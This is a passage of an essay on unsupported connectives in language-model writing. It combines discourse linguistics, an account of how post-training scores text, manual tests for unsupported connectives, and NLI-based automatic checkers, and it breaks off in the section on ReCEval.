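# Rhetorical and propositional coherence in text from post-trained language models

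## Cohesion, coherence and how language models learn to write

Rhetorical coherence is the impression that a text hangs together. Connectives such as "because" and "however" produce it, and so do parallel phrasing, rhythm and repeated words. Propositional coherence is the property of a text whose statements really stand in the relations the text presents them as having. In careful writing the two usually go together. In this invented passage they do not:

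> The town library reopened in March after two years of repairs. Visitors stay longer than they used to, because the building dates from 1911. The reading room has tall windows, but the catalogue lists books by author.

The passage reads smoothly, and every statement in it could be true. But the building was just as old before the repairs, so its age cannot explain why visitors now stay longer. The "but" also marks a contrast that isn't there, because tall windows give readers no reason to expect a different sort of catalogue.

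Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes write like this. Studying how often they do so, and why, requires a little linguistics and machine learning.

### Cohesion and coherence

Linguists call the visible ties between sentences cohesion. In the standard account, *Cohesion in English* (1976), M. A. K. Halliday and Ruqaiya Hasan define a tie as a link between two elements of a text where the reader needs one to interpret the other, and they sort ties into five kinds. Reference mostly uses pronouns. In "Anna rang. She was late", the reader needs the first sentence to know who "she" is. Substitution replaces an earlier word with a stand-in ("My laptop broke. I bought a new one"), and ellipsis omits the word ("Anna ordered two coffees. Ben ordered three"). Conjunction covers connectives such as "but", "so" and "then". Lexical cohesion comes from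 repeating a word or choosing a related one.

Coherence is a matter of content. The RST site's *Introduction to RST*, a guide to one theory of text structure, describes it as "the absence of non-sequiturs and gaps", meaning that every part has an evident reason for being there and nothing seems to be missing.

A text can have either cohesion or coherence without the other. In "Don't wait for dinner. My train is stuck outside Leeds," no pronoun refers back, no word recurs and no connective joins the sentences, but readers can see that the second gives the reason for the first. "The bakery sells rye bread. Rye is therefore also a town in Sussex" makes no sense, even though it repeats "rye" and links the sentences with "therefore".

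Cohesion and coherence can also be separated in real prose. Stefanowitsch (2020), in *From clause to text*, took an encyclopedia entry on apple corers, removed the pronouns and linking words, and rephrased each sentence so that it could stand alone. The entry became clumsy but stayed coherent. Putting the first five clauses of the original in random order destroyed the coherence, although the topic and information were the same. Stefanowitsch adds that cohesion and coherence correlate very highly in natural language use. Readers therefore have fair grounds for trusting connectives, since a "because" usually does come with a reason.

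Counting cohesive ties is a poor way to measure coherence. For *The Cohesion Concept's Relationship to the Coherence of Text*, Tierney and Mosenthal (1981) collected 24 essays from twelve final-year school students, half on the life of Nathaniel Hawthorne and half on evil in his fiction. All the students worked from the same outlines. The essays averaged 92 cohesive ties in about 310 words. Three teachers of college rhetoric ranked the essays on each topic for coherence. The mix of ties varied with the topic but did not predict the rankings. The share of ties that referred to Hawthorne correlated with coherence at −0.47 among the biographies and −0.14 among the other essays, so essays with a larger share of these ties tended, if anything, to rank lower.

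One measure correlated better with rank. Essays ranked lower when a larger share of their connecting phrases only indicated time (−0.67 and −0.68). Tierney and Mosenthal put little weight on this, since a single phrase of another type was often enough to change an essay's figure. The sample was also only twelve students, and the shared outlines may have made their essays more alike. The study cannot settle how cohesion and coherence relate in general, but it does not support measuring coherence by counting cohesive ties.

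Coherence also depends on the reader. Halliday and Hasan give the example of a recipe in which the cook washes and cores six cooking apples and then puts "them" into a dish. They argue that the link between "them" and the apples helps to make the two sentences a text. Morgan (1978) objected in *Toward a Rational Model of Discourse Comprehension* that this account is circular. The word "them" could also refer to the writer's bachelor uncles, and readers settle on the apples because they already assume that the recipe makes sense. Carrell (1982) concluded more broadly in *Cohesion Is Not Coherence* that a list of textual features cannot account for coherence if it ignores what the reader brings to the text.

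Just as readers can work out what an unclear "them" refers to, they can also supply the missing logic behind a bad "because". A reader of the library passage may fill in details that justify the "because", such as oak panelling and a sense of history, without noticing that anything is wrong. This will make the fault hard to measure, since the people checking for it may do the same.

### Discourse relations

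The sentence about the train gives the reason for the sentence about dinner. Linguists call such a link between two stretches of text a discourse relation. A relation is explicit when a connective marks it and implicit when the reader has to infer it.

| Relation | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The match was off because the pitch had frozen. | The match was off. The pitch had frozen. |
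| Contrast | Ana likes the sea, but her brother prefers the hills. | Ana likes the sea. Her brother prefers the hills. |
| Elaboration | The museum is small. Specifically, it has two rooms. | The museum is small. It has two rooms. |

Researchers who annotate these relations mostly use one of two schemes. William Mann and Sandra Thompson set out the first, Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST), in 1988. An analyst using RST joins all the clauses of a text into a single tree and judges which relations the writer plausibly intended, whatever the wording. The second is that of the Penn Discourse Treebank (PDTB), a collection of annotated *Wall Street Journal* articles. Its annotators label relations locally and, where they can, tie them to a connective that is present or that they could insert. In *eRST*, Zeldes, Aoyama and colleagues (2024) call the lack of higher-level structure a major shortcoming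 of the PDTB, though they grant that leaving it out makes annotation easier.

Implicit relations, which readers must infer because the writer left out the connective, are nearly as common as explicit ones, at least in newspapers. *GDTB* (Liu, Aoyama and colleagues, 2024) reports 24,238 explicit and 21,781 implicit relations among the 53,628 annotations in the PDTB's third version. The paper's own corpus spans 16 genres, from court transcripts to video blogs, and has 7,202 explicit and 4,503 implicit relations.

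They can do so because the relation does not depend on the word. Prasad, Webber and Joshi (2014), in *Reflections on the Penn Discourse TreeBank, Comparable Corpora, and Complementary Annotation*, give the example of a news report in which a sentence about a government agency imposing a gradual ban on asbestos is followed by a prediction that almost all remaining uses will be illegal by 1997. Inserting "as a result" between the sentences leaves the meaning unchanged. In the library passage, by contrast, few readers would guess that the writer had a cause in mind if "because" were deleted.

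Neither scheme is a tool for finding such cases. A PDTB annotator who meets a "because" records the sense it signals and the two spans it joins. The PDTB has a label for the absence of a relation, NoRel, but annotators give it only to neighbouring sentences with no connective linking them. They used it 254 times among the 40,600 annotations of the second version. An RST analyst looks for a reading in which the text makes sense.

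RST does, however, supply the important idea that a relation has content of its own. The RST site illustrates this with a magazine abstract about Darwin as a geologist. The abstract includes the remark that Darwin's work contributed significantly to geology, which is evidence that he really did work as a geologist. Readers understand this even though the word "evidence" never appears. A version of the abstract that denied this link would be incoherent, though it would not contradict itself.

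A writer who puts "because" between two statements also claims that the second is a reason for the first. This claim can be false even when both statements are true. If it is false on every reasonable reading, the "because" is an unsupported connective.

### How language models learn to write

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first phase of training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training program computes a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is 0.69 if that probability was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01. Training adjusts the model's internal weights to reduce the average penalty. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text a user gives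 it.

Suppose the training text contains "The match was off because the pitch had frozen." The model incurs a separate penalty for each word and for the full stop. The training loss adds these penalties together, and none of them measures whether a frozen pitch is a reason to call off a match.

The model may still learn something about frozen pitches. People mostly write "because" when they have a reason to give, and a model that has learned something about football and winter will put more probability on "frozen" than one that has not. Next-token prediction therefore favours getting the relation right, to the extent that this helps predict the words. It also favours copying writers who use connectives to join unrelated statements, wherever the training text includes them.

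Post-training is all the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. It commonly begins with training the model to imitate example answers, written by people or other models, to a range of prompts. Developers use the same token-by-token penalty as before, usually applying it only to the answers. The penalty still measures how well the model predicted each token of the example, regardless of whether a "because" in the example was justified.

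Preference tuning works on whole answers. A person or a model compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then train a reward model, which gives any answer a single number, to agree with those choices. The usual formula goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) sets out its modern use. For two answers A and B:

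P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores, and the logistic function σ turns the difference between them into a probability. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model gives A an 82% chance of being preferred. The penalty is again a negative logarithm. It is 0.20 if the rater picked A and 1.70 if the rater picked B, in which case training raises B's score relative to A's.

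Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would have given the same figures, because only the difference between them matters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats a reward model as a proxy that developers train from comparisons, and warns against reading its scores as absolute measurements.

Now let A be a full and friendly answer that includes the sentence about the library's age, and B a plainer answer without it. A rater who picks A may have liked its detail, tone or flow, and may never have noticed the "because". The training data record only that A won. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues more generally that the training objective captures the preference but not the qualities that decided it, so the reward model has to rely on patterns across many similar comparisons. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) points out that the standard objective also doesn't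 account for how much better the winner was, so narrow and decisive wins are treated the same way.

A reward model could still learn to penalize empty connectives if raters consistently preferred answers without them. Whether it does depends largely on what raters notice, which is an empirical question.

Once developers have a reward model, they use reinforcement learning to train the assistant to produce higher-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The reward is typically one number for the whole answer, so connectives are not scored separately. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the assistant directly on the pairs of answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that an implicit reward difference then replaces the explicit one, so training still compares whole answers.

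Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) suits tasks where a program can check the result, such as math problems with known answers or code with tests. The model writes its intermediate reasoning, called a trace, and then a final answer. In the simplest version, the program checks only the answer and returns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the right answer is 42, a trace that reaches it through a "therefore" that doesn't follow from the steps before it gets the same reward as a sound derivation.

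There is also some indirect pressure here, because bad steps tend to produce wrong answers, but it applies only to the steps the answer depends on. A "because" in the surrounding explanation can remain even if it doesn't introduce a real reason.

Developers could score the relation between two clauses separately, for instance by telling raters to check every connective, but no stage of training requires it. This is only a reason for suspicion, since the indirect pressures might be strong enough.

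Three questions follow. How can researchers detect unsupported connectives reliably enough to count them? Does post-training make them more common than in the base model? If so, why? No published study appears to count unsupported connectives before and after post-training, so most of the evidence on the effects of training is indirect.

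## When a connective signals a relation that is not there

### What connectives require

A writer can join almost any two true statements with "and" without saying anything false. "Because", "therefore", "but" and "for example" are riskier, since each adds a claim about how the two statements are related.

The linguist Andrew Kehler, in *Coherence, Reference, and the Theory of Grammar* (2002), states the causal claims as conditionals. A reader who follows "The road is shut because a tree fell on it" has to accept that a fallen tree normally shuts a road. "But" often signals that an expectation has failed. A reader who follows "The soup is a week old but safe to eat" has to accept that soup that old is normally unsafe.

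| Form | Condition | Met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| A because B | B is a reason for A: if B, then normally A | The road is shut because a tree fell on it. | The road is shut because it has a name. |
| A, therefore B | A is a reason for B: if A, then normally B | The shop sells only shoes. Therefore it has no bread. | The shop sells only shoes. Therefore it opened in May. |
| A but B | A suggests that B is false, or A and B differ on some point of comparison, or they pull a decision in opposite directions | The flat is small but cheap. | The flat is small, but spoons have handles. |
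| A. For example, B | B is an instance of A | Some birds cannot fly. For example, penguins only swim and walk. | Some birds cannot fly. For example, eagles have sharp eyes. |

"Normally" is a little too strong. Most smokers never get lung cancer, yet "He has lung cancer because he smoked for forty years" is a good sentence. "Because" works here as long as smoking can cause the cancer and makes it more likely.

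To decide whether a connective is unsupported, a checker assumes that both clauses are true and asks whether, given the context, the signalled relation would hold on at least one reasonable reading. The sentence about the tree passes this test even if the tree fell on a different road. The sentence would then be false, but a reader can still see how a fallen tree would shut a road.

### Constructions that do the same work

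Sentence patterns can also signal a relation. "Not X but Y" and its two-sentence version, "It's not X. It's Y", signal a correction. X and Y must be rival answers to the same question, and someone must have believed X or been likely to. "A whale is not a fish but a mammal" meets both conditions, since many people have thought whales were fish. "The new timetable is not a cage but a map" meets neither, unless someone had complained that the timetable was too restrictive.

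Many readers now associate this construction with chatbots. In The Atlantic's *The Biggest Tell That Something Was Written By AI* (2026), Eve Fairbanks mentions tutorials on disguising AI text that tell people to remove it, along with em dashes and colons. Anyone who followed this advice would also remove the sentence about whales. The timetable sentence is bad because it rejects a view that nobody holds, and rephrasing it as "The new timetable is a map rather than a cage" doesn't fix that.

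"From X to Y" signals a range, which is sometimes ordered, as in "from Monday to Friday". Looser uses need at least two distant members of one category, as in "everything from folk songs to opera". If a festival offers "everything from jazz to adequate parking", the phrase signals a range, but there is no clear category that includes both items and others between them.

A comparison needs a property that both things share. "Like a sieve, his memory lets most things through" has one, but "Like a river, the committee has eleven members" does not, because rivers don't have members.

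A participle can signal the same relation as "because" or "which shows that". In "The museum opened in 1962, reflecting the town's love of the sea", the writer presents an opening date as evidence of a love of the sea. Researchers who search a text for a fixed list of connectives would miss this sentence and most of the others above. They would undercount these relations, and the undercount might be larger for some writers than for others.

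### Pseudo-coherence

The Finnish linguist Nils Erik Enkvist described something close to this fault in a 1978 paper and called it pseudo-coherence. His example, which Brown and Yule reprint in their textbook *Discourse Analysis* (1983), begins with the purchase of a Ford. It moves to a black car in which President Wilson rode down the Champs-Élysées, then to Black English, discussions between presidents that ended last week, and the number of days in a week. It ends with a cat on a mat and the sentence "Mat has three letters."

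Each sentence in the passage picks up a word or idea from the one before, but the passage as a whole isn't about anything. Brown and Yule suspect that readers try to connect the first few sentences anyway, and keep expecting the next one to make sense of the rest.

Enkvist's chain contains no "because" or "but". Its links are mostly repeated words, which suggest a connection without committing the writer to a particular one. An unsupported connective is worse in this respect because it commits the writer to a specific relation.

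Giora (1985) reports in *Notes towards a Theory of Text Coherence* that Tanya Reinhart's 1980 account requires a coherent text to be cohesive, consistent and relevant. Neighbouring sentences can be cohesive because they share a referent in the right position or because a connective links them. On this account, any connective is enough for cohesion, so only the consistency and relevance requirements can rule out a misused one.

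Giora argues that a connective does not make a text coherent, and illustrates this by altering one of Reinhart's examples. In the original, the first man lands on the moon, and "at the same time" a boy in Alabama dies of untreated pneumonia. Giora keeps the moon landing and the connective but replaces the boy with a fly in an aunt's soup, then adds, "Her soup, however, did not even taste of chocolate." Giora says the original is coherent because a reader can tell that it is about something, such as the unfair distribution of resources, while the altered version has no such topic.

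Giora's argument is about topics, but the rewrite also contains a clearly unsupported connective, "however". "However" requires a contrast, and a fly in the soup gives no reason to expect chocolate. "At the same time" requires only that two events coincide, and a fly could well have landed in some soup during the moon landing, so that connective is supported even though its sentence is just as pointless.

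### Other faults that look similar

Much bad prose has nothing wrong with its connectives. These examples put several faults beside the one at issue:

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Falsehood | The café closed early because the oven broke. (In fact there was a power cut.) |
| Contradiction | The café closed at noon. It served lunch until three. |
| Vagueness | The café closed early because of various factors. |
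| Repetition | The café closed early. It shut before its usual time. |
| Topic drift | The café closed early because the oven broke. The oven came from Turin. Turin hosted the Winter Olympics in 2006. |
| Unsupported connective | The café closed early because its cups are blue. |

A checker has to find out what happened at the café to catch the false claim. The sentence about the blue cups doesn't require that investigation, because the cups' colour has no apparent connection to the closing time even after a checker confirms both.

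Enkvist's example of contradiction is a speaker who plans to have lunch tomorrow with a grandmother who died twenty years ago. Abadi (1995), in *Coherence/Incoherence in stories by S.Y. Agnon*, cites this example and finds similar contradictions in the Hebrew novelist's work. In one story, the narrator's dead grandfather slips and falls, but the narrator is not alarmed, since the grandfather is dead and the dead have no physical sensations. Abadi argues that the grandfather must have a body to fall, yet his lack of sensations implies that he has none. Abadi adds that the causal words "since" and "for" emphasize the incoherence.

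They may well do so, but both are supported. If the dead feel nothing, that is a good reason not to worry when one of them falls over. The contradiction is in the description of the grandfather, and it would remain if Agnon had left the connectives out.

Vagueness is harder to distinguish from an unsupported connective. In "The café closed early because of various factors", the "because" is supported, since various factors could certainly close a café, but only because the writer has said so little. A vague clause can also hide an unsupported connective, since a checker who can't tell what the clause means can't tell whether it is a reason for anything. Repetition becomes an unsupported connective when a writer joins the two versions with "because", as in "The café closed early because it shut before its usual time", where the second clause restates the first without explaining it.

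A text can drift off topic even when every connective is correct. Ulbaek (2016) quotes an example by the linguist Teun van Dijk. John is ill, so he calls the doctor, but the doctor can't come because his wife wants to go to the theatre. They are going to see *Othello*, which she thinks they can't miss because of something about Shakespeare. Each "so", "but" and "because" signals a relation that is there, yet by the end the passage is no longer about John. Checking only for unsupported connectives would miss this drift.

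Writers can make a change of topic acceptable by announcing it. In *What's a Coherent Text?* (1985), Giora discusses a novel by Ludvík Vaculík that jumps between a bank and a family pet. The jumps are acceptable because the narrator announces them, for instance with "Let's not discuss the bank, kids". "By the way" also announces a change of topic. Since writers can always acknowledge that two sentences are unrelated, it is harder to excuse a false "because" as a necessary transition.

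### Hard cases

Most ordinary arguments leave a premise out. "She can't vote, because she is sixteen" depends on a minimum voting age that the speaker doesn't mention. The "because" is still supported, since listeners know the rule.

Sometimes the premise that justifies a connective comes after it. One of Giora's examples begins, "Ronit is never home nowadays because she lives near school." This seems odd on its own, since living near school should make it easier to be at home. The next sentence explains that school is the centre of the children's social life. A checker who judged the "because" before reading that sentence would misjudge it.

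In other cases only some readers know the premise that the connective relies on. Enkvist (1988), in *Interpretability, Text Strategies, and Text Types*, tells a short story in which a goalkeeper lies on the ground, the ball rolls over a white line, a whistle blows and the referee declares the kick offside. People who know football follow it easily. Enkvist adds that a nuclear physicist will get more out of a physics text than a layperson. So a "therefore" in a physics paper may puzzle a checker only because the checker isn't a physicist. Checkers should judge a connective by what the intended readers know, so some texts need expert checkers.

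In "He is home, because the lights are on", the lights are a reason for believing that he is home, not the cause of his being there. Eve Sweetser, in *From Etymology to Pragmatics* (1990), distinguishes three uses of "because". It can introduce the cause of an event, a reason for believing something, or a reason for saying something, as in "What are you doing tonight, because there's a good film on", where the film is the speaker's reason for asking. A "because" is unsupported only if it fails in all three uses. The one in the library example does, since the building's age doesn't cause longer visits, isn't evidence of them, and doesn't explain why anyone would mention them.

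When a sentence uses a metaphor, the checker has to work out the comparison before testing the connective. "Her argument collapsed because it had no foundations" treats an argument as a building, and the foundations correspond to the evidence that supports it. "Her argument collapsed because its windows faced north" uses the same metaphor, but nothing in an argument corresponds to the direction a building's windows face. So a metaphor can support a connective, but identifying one isn't enough to show that it does.

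Jokes often depend on a coherence relation that does not hold. In *Clause-internal coherence*, Hobbs recalls being known in a jogging group for taking shortcuts. After a rainy day Hobbs suggested, "Let's take the muddy way," and everyone laughed. If Hobbs had said "the short way", the shortness would have been the reason for choosing it. The listeners took "muddy" as a reason too, so Hobbs seemed to want to run there because of the mud.

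The joggers inferred a "because" that nobody had said, saw which premise it needed (that Hobbs liked mud), and found the premise absurd. A comic writer who adds the word, as in "Let's go that way, because it's muddy", uses an unsupported connective on purpose. The definition still applies, but the connective isn't a fault, because the audience is supposed to notice that it is unsupported.

Enkvist discusses a 1913 poem by the Russian futurist Aleksei Kruchenykh, written in words that have no definite meaning. Readers who can't tell what the poem refers to ask instead why someone would write it, and conclude that it is a revolt against literary tradition. If a "therefore" in such a poem connects nothing, readers can take that as part of the revolt. They can't read a drainage report that way, because its writer is presumably serious. Intent also matters when language models grade text, since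 they sometimes give high marks to text that was meant as nonsense.

### The charity objection

With enough ingenuity, a reader can invent a relation between almost any two clauses. Given "The café closed early because its cups are blue", a reader might suppose that an inspector had just found lead in the blue glaze, or that the owner is superstitious about the colour. The definition of an unsupported connective may therefore apply to nothing.

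The linguists give this objection some support. Enkvist calls man "a meaning-hunting animal". Brown and Yule decline to look for formal features that a text must have, and conclude that "Texts are what hearers and readers treat as texts." Enkvist's 1978 definition, which Abadi quotes, calls a text coherent if its sentences fit a single possible world in the receiver's experience or imagination. A text about lunch with a dead grandmother fits the world of a spiritualist or a science-fiction writer. If an imagined world is enough, the blue cups example is coherent too.

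Hobbs (1979), in *Coherence and coreference*, describes part of how readers find a relation between sentences. Hobbs defines coherence relations by the inferences that a reader can draw from each stretch of text. Often two sentences would satisfy one of these definitions if two of their noun phrases referred to the same thing, and readers then assume that they do. This is usually sensible, and conversation would take much more effort without it. But Hobbs's account leaves open how much readers can assume before they are supplying the relation themselves.

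One answer is to separate two questions that the objection conflates. A checker first writes down the premise that the relation needs, then asks whether the context makes it available. The premise can come from the surrounding text, from what the intended readers already know, or from the conventions of the genre. Abadi describes an Agnon fable in which a boy follows a goat into a cave in Europe and comes out in the Land of Israel. Abadi counts the story as coherent because legends allow such events. A news report would need to explain how the boy got there.

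On this approach the lead glaze is a possible premise but not an available one. The text doesn't mention it, it isn't common knowledge, and the reader's only reason to believe in it is that the "because" would otherwise make no sense.

Enkvist's 1988 definition is closer to this standard than the earlier one. By that definition, a piece of discourse is interpretable to people who can build a suitable world around it "under the prevailing circumstances", and those circumstances rule out a good deal. Brown and Yule also accept limits. Someone who reads straight across the columns of a newspaper's small ads can find sequences that seem to belong together, but Brown and Yule think it would be perverse to interpret them as a text. Readers interpret words charitably only when somebody has presented them as a single text, which is unfortunately how they receive a chatbot's answer.

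A weakness of this answer is that people often use "because" to convey a premise their listeners don't already know. A stranger who hears "Priya is in a good mood because it's raining" learns that Priya likes rain, or perhaps that her garden needs it. The stranger is right to infer this from the connective, since people who say "because" usually have a reason in mind.

But someone checking text from a language model can't assume that the writer had a reason. A checker who treats each "because" as evidence for its own premise will never find a bad one. Checkers therefore need a stricter rule than ordinary readers do, though it will sometimes wrongly reject sentences like the one about Priya. A useful rule accepts ordinary premises (people differ in their feelings about rain) and rejects those that need a special story (someone has just found lead in the glaze). The line between the two is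 not sharp, so careful checkers will disagree about some cases. A study should report how often they disagree, and should apply the same rule to human writing to see how many sound sentences it rejects.

### Four tests

Giora complains that anyone can call a bad text "cohesive but incoherent" without giving others a way to check. The same complaint would apply to calling a connective unsupported merely because it feels wrong. Four simple tests give checkers a more definite basis for disagreement. People can apply them by hand, and software can attempt versions of them.

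One way to test a connective is to delete it. If readers would still infer the same relation, the clauses support it. For example, readers of "The match was off. The pitch had frozen" would easily infer the cause without "because". Failing the test is only weak evidence that the relation is absent, because a connective may tell readers something they couldn't have guessed. Without its "because", the sentence about Priya becomes two unrelated remarks about her mood and the weather.

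One way to test a connective is to replace it with one that signals a conflicting relation. Changing "because" to "although" in "The match was off because the pitch had frozen" makes the sentence plainly wrong, so the "because" depended on what the clauses said. If a sentence makes just as much sense after the change, the original connective is suspect. But some sound sentences also make sense with either connective. "He swims every day because he is eighty" and "He swims every day although he is eighty" both work, since old age is a reason to exercise and also an obstacle to it.

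The least reliable of the tests is to reverse the clauses. Reversing "The match was off because the pitch had frozen" gives "The pitch had frozen because the match was off", which is absurd and suggests that the original order mattered. But "The lights are on because he is home" and "He is home, because the lights are on" both make sense, since people often infer a cause from its effect. With "but" and "while", the order often makes little difference.

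In the **missing-premise test**, the checker writes out what would have to be true for the relation to hold, then looks for it in the context. The verdict should rest on this test. The other tests mainly help the checker find connectives worth checking this way.

The "because" in the library passage shows how the results can conflict. The connective fails the deletion test, and "Visitors stay longer than they used to, although the building dates from 1911" is no harder to follow than the original. Reversing the clauses makes the sentence worse, because longer visits today can't explain why a building dates from 1911, so the original seems acceptable on this test alone. But the missing premise, that the building's age could have changed how long people stay, has no support in the passage or in common knowledge.

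### A raccoon with a conference badge

In an essay, Fairbanks describes asking ChatGPT Pro whether it could viciously dismantle an argument about the stock market. It replied that it could be dismissive of several things, including market delusions "wearing a little tech-futurist hat". When Fairbanks asked why the hat was little, it answered that "little" was funnier because it made the delusion look like a raccoon that had found a conference badge. Fairbanks then asked why it was a raccoon and not a dog or a frog, and received a long reply about the habits of raccoons and frogs. Fairbanks concludes that all the sentences are grammatically perfect and make no sense.

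This is too harsh on at least one of them. The reply describes a party of venture capitalists "where everyone is saying 'alignment' but meaning 'exit liquidity'". "Alignment" means making AI systems do what people intend, and "exit liquidity" is slang for the buyers who let earlier investors cash out. The contrast is still obvious without "but". Replacing "but" with "therefore" removes the joke, and reversing the two terms makes it a different joke, about idealists who pretend to be greedy. The "but" is supported because readers know the missing premise, that people normally mean the fine words they use.

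The reply's direct answer to the question is weaker: "Raccoons live in alleys, storm drains, garbage nights, and morally humid environments." It contains no "because", but Fairbanks had asked why, so one is implied. Without the question, the sentence is a remark about where raccoons live, which nobody would take as a reason for putting one in a joke. "Although" would fit less well than the implied "because", since alleys and garbage do suit a shabby investor. Reversing the relation doesn't help, since raccoons obviously don't live in alleys for the sake of the joke.

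The answer's reasoning works only if these surroundings suit raccoons better than they suit dogs or frogs. That is plausible for garbage, but much less plausible for storm drains and humidity, which suit frogs well and therefore favor choosing a frog.

The next example is "Frogs have existential agency, while raccoons have logistical agency." Deleting "while" changes little, because the parallel phrasing still signals a contrast. Replacing it with "because" makes the sentence absurd, but a reader would struggle to say what had been lost. Reversing the clauses is uninformative, since this kind of contrast works in either order. Swapping the adjectives is more revealing, because "Frogs have logistical agency, while raccoons have existential agency" sounds just as wise as the original.

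The contrast holds only if existential and logistical agency are two kinds of the same thing, with frogs having one and raccoons the other. According to the reply, a frog at the party would seem like an omen, whereas a raccoon would seem to have got itself onto the guest list. This contrast between a creature that means something and one that arranges something is intelligible, and it explains "logistical agency" fairly well. But an omen doesn't do anything, so it is hard to see what agency the frog is supposed to have. A strict checker would call the "while" unsupported, and a lenient one might call the whole sentence vague instead. Fairbanks quotes the reply with several cuts, and the missing parts may have contained a better explanation.

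In ChatGPT's defence, Fairbanks asked it to justify a joke. Few jokes would hold up to the question "Why not a frog?", and a human comedian might well have answered with more nonsense. *The LLM Style*, a post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, comes close to this point when it notes that Fairbanks asked the model to predict a response to a query, and then to predict a response to a query about that response. The post still concludes that the exercise "works well enough". If the raccoon reply was meant to be funny, its connectives should get the same leeway as the joggers' muddy path.

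The defence explains why the program kept going, and it weakens the essay's claim that all substantially AI-generated writing is like this "under the hood". One playful conversation, steered by an editor pressing for reasons, can't establish a claim that general. ChatGPT's later agreement that the metaphor made no sense is also weak evidence, because Fairbanks had suggested this first.

The defence is weaker for the frog. Fairbanks was asking to understand how the program chose its phrases, and there are good short answers to why a joke has a raccoon in it. It would have been fine to say that raccoons look like small burglars and go through the bins, or that there was no particular reason and a raccoon simply sounded funnier.

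## Checking neighbouring sentences for entailment

Writing out the missing premise for every connective is slow, so researchers who want to check thousands of connectives need software. The obvious candidate is a natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier that labels whether one piece of text entails another, contradicts it, or does neither.

An NLI model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and returns probabilities for three labels, which add up to 1. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) defines a pair as an entailment if a reader can infer the hypothesis from the premise, a contradiction if the reader can infer that the hypothesis is false, and neutral otherwise. For example, the premise that two people are hugging entails the hypothesis that they are showing affection. The premise that someone is running a coding example contradicts the hypothesis that they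 are sleeping. People who are performing for us may or may not be famous, so that pair is neutral.

These models learn from large collections of labelled sentence pairs. For SNLI, one of the best known, crowd workers wrote hypotheses to go with image captions (Sadat and Caragea, 2022, *SciNLI*). SNLI has 550,152 training pairs, but image captions rarely contain arguments.

A researcher could use an NLI model to check two invented sentences, "The bridge closed, so ferry traffic doubled" and "The bridge closed, so its paint is blue," by removing the "so" and entering the clauses of each as premise and hypothesis. A good model should label both pairs neutral, because a closed bridge doesn't guarantee busier ferries (there may be another bridge nearby) and implies nothing about the colour of its paint. The label therefore doesn't distinguish the sensible sentence from the absurd one. Researchers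 have tried accepting neutral pairs, which lets the absurd sentence pass, and rejecting them, which also excludes the sensible one.

### Accepting neutral pairs

Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, present a set of automatic scores for language models' reasoning traces. One of them runs an NLI model on every pair of steps and keeps only the worst result:

self-consistency = 1 − (highest probability of contradiction between any two steps)

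If the worst pair has a contradiction probability of 0.9, the chain scores 0.1. A chain of unrelated steps scores close to 1.

Golovneva and colleagues compared their NLI-based scores with errors that experts had marked in reasoning by models of the GPT-3 generation. The highest correlation across several types of error was moderate on each of five datasets, between 0.345 and 0.584 (0 means no association and 1 a perfect one).

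One of their examples would be hard for a contradiction check. Shelley, who is from Virginia, is visiting the city with the famous market where they throw the fish, and goes home next Tuesday. GPT-3 was asked whether she was likely to be near the Pacific this weekend. It answered no, reasoning that Tuesday is the travel day, "so she will likely not be traveling this weekend." That inference is sound, but it supports answering yes, because she would still be in the city. An NLI model can detect the conflict only if it learned in training that the market is in Seattle.

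For *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs* (2023), Mündler, He and colleagues had four chat models write encyclopedia-style descriptions of 30 subjects. They then asked the same model to write each sentence again, giving it the preceding text but leaving out the key fact. For instance, one description gave the researcher William T. Freeman's birth date as August 1955, while the second attempt gave 1960. He was born in 1957. The share of sentences that led to at least one contradiction ranged from 15.7% for GPT-4 to 22.9% for the much smaller Vicuna-13B. A language model prompted to detect the contradictions had an F1 score of about 80%, a measure that is high only if the detector finds most of the real cases and most of its flags are right.

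However, a user would have seen only one of the two birth dates. The study measures how reliably these 2023 models produced the same fact twice, and Mündler and colleagues leave contradictions between different parts of a text to future work. The contradiction rate does not show whether neighbouring sentences were properly connected or clashed.

Searching for contradictions can also penalize good writing. "The bridge is closed, but cyclists can still cross it" makes sense because a closed bridge normally keeps people off. The same expectation may lead an NLI model to label the two clauses a contradiction. *Discourse Marker Augmented Network with Reinforcement Learning for Natural Language Inference* (2019) provides some evidence of a link between contrast words and this label. It describes an NLI system that first learns to predict connectives. Leaving "but" or "although" out of that first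 stage sharply reduced accuracy, most of all on contradictions.

Newer models often correct themselves partway through a reasoning trace. In their survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) point out that existing metrics give these traces lower scores because a correction contradicts the mistake it corrects.

### Rejecting neutral pairs

A stricter check requires entailment. *ReCEval* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023) splits each reasoning step into smaller claims, treats one as the conclusion and the rest as premises, and uses an NLI model to estimate the probability that the premises entail the conclusion. A neutral pair gets a low score. This is close to checking whether a claim introduced by "so" follows from the claims before it.

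Their example is a model's explanation of what keeps the Moon in orbit. One step starts from the facts that the Moon is a moon and the Earth is a planet, and concludes that both are planets. A strict check should reject that. But they also count "Gravity causes orbits, so gravity causes moon to orbit earth" as an error because it assumes that the Moon orbits the Earth, which few readers would object to.

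Prasad and colleagues recognize that informal reasoning leaves premises out, so they add a looser score. It measures how much easier the premise makes it for a language model to produce the conclusion:

score = log P(conclusion, given the premise) − log P(conclusion alone)

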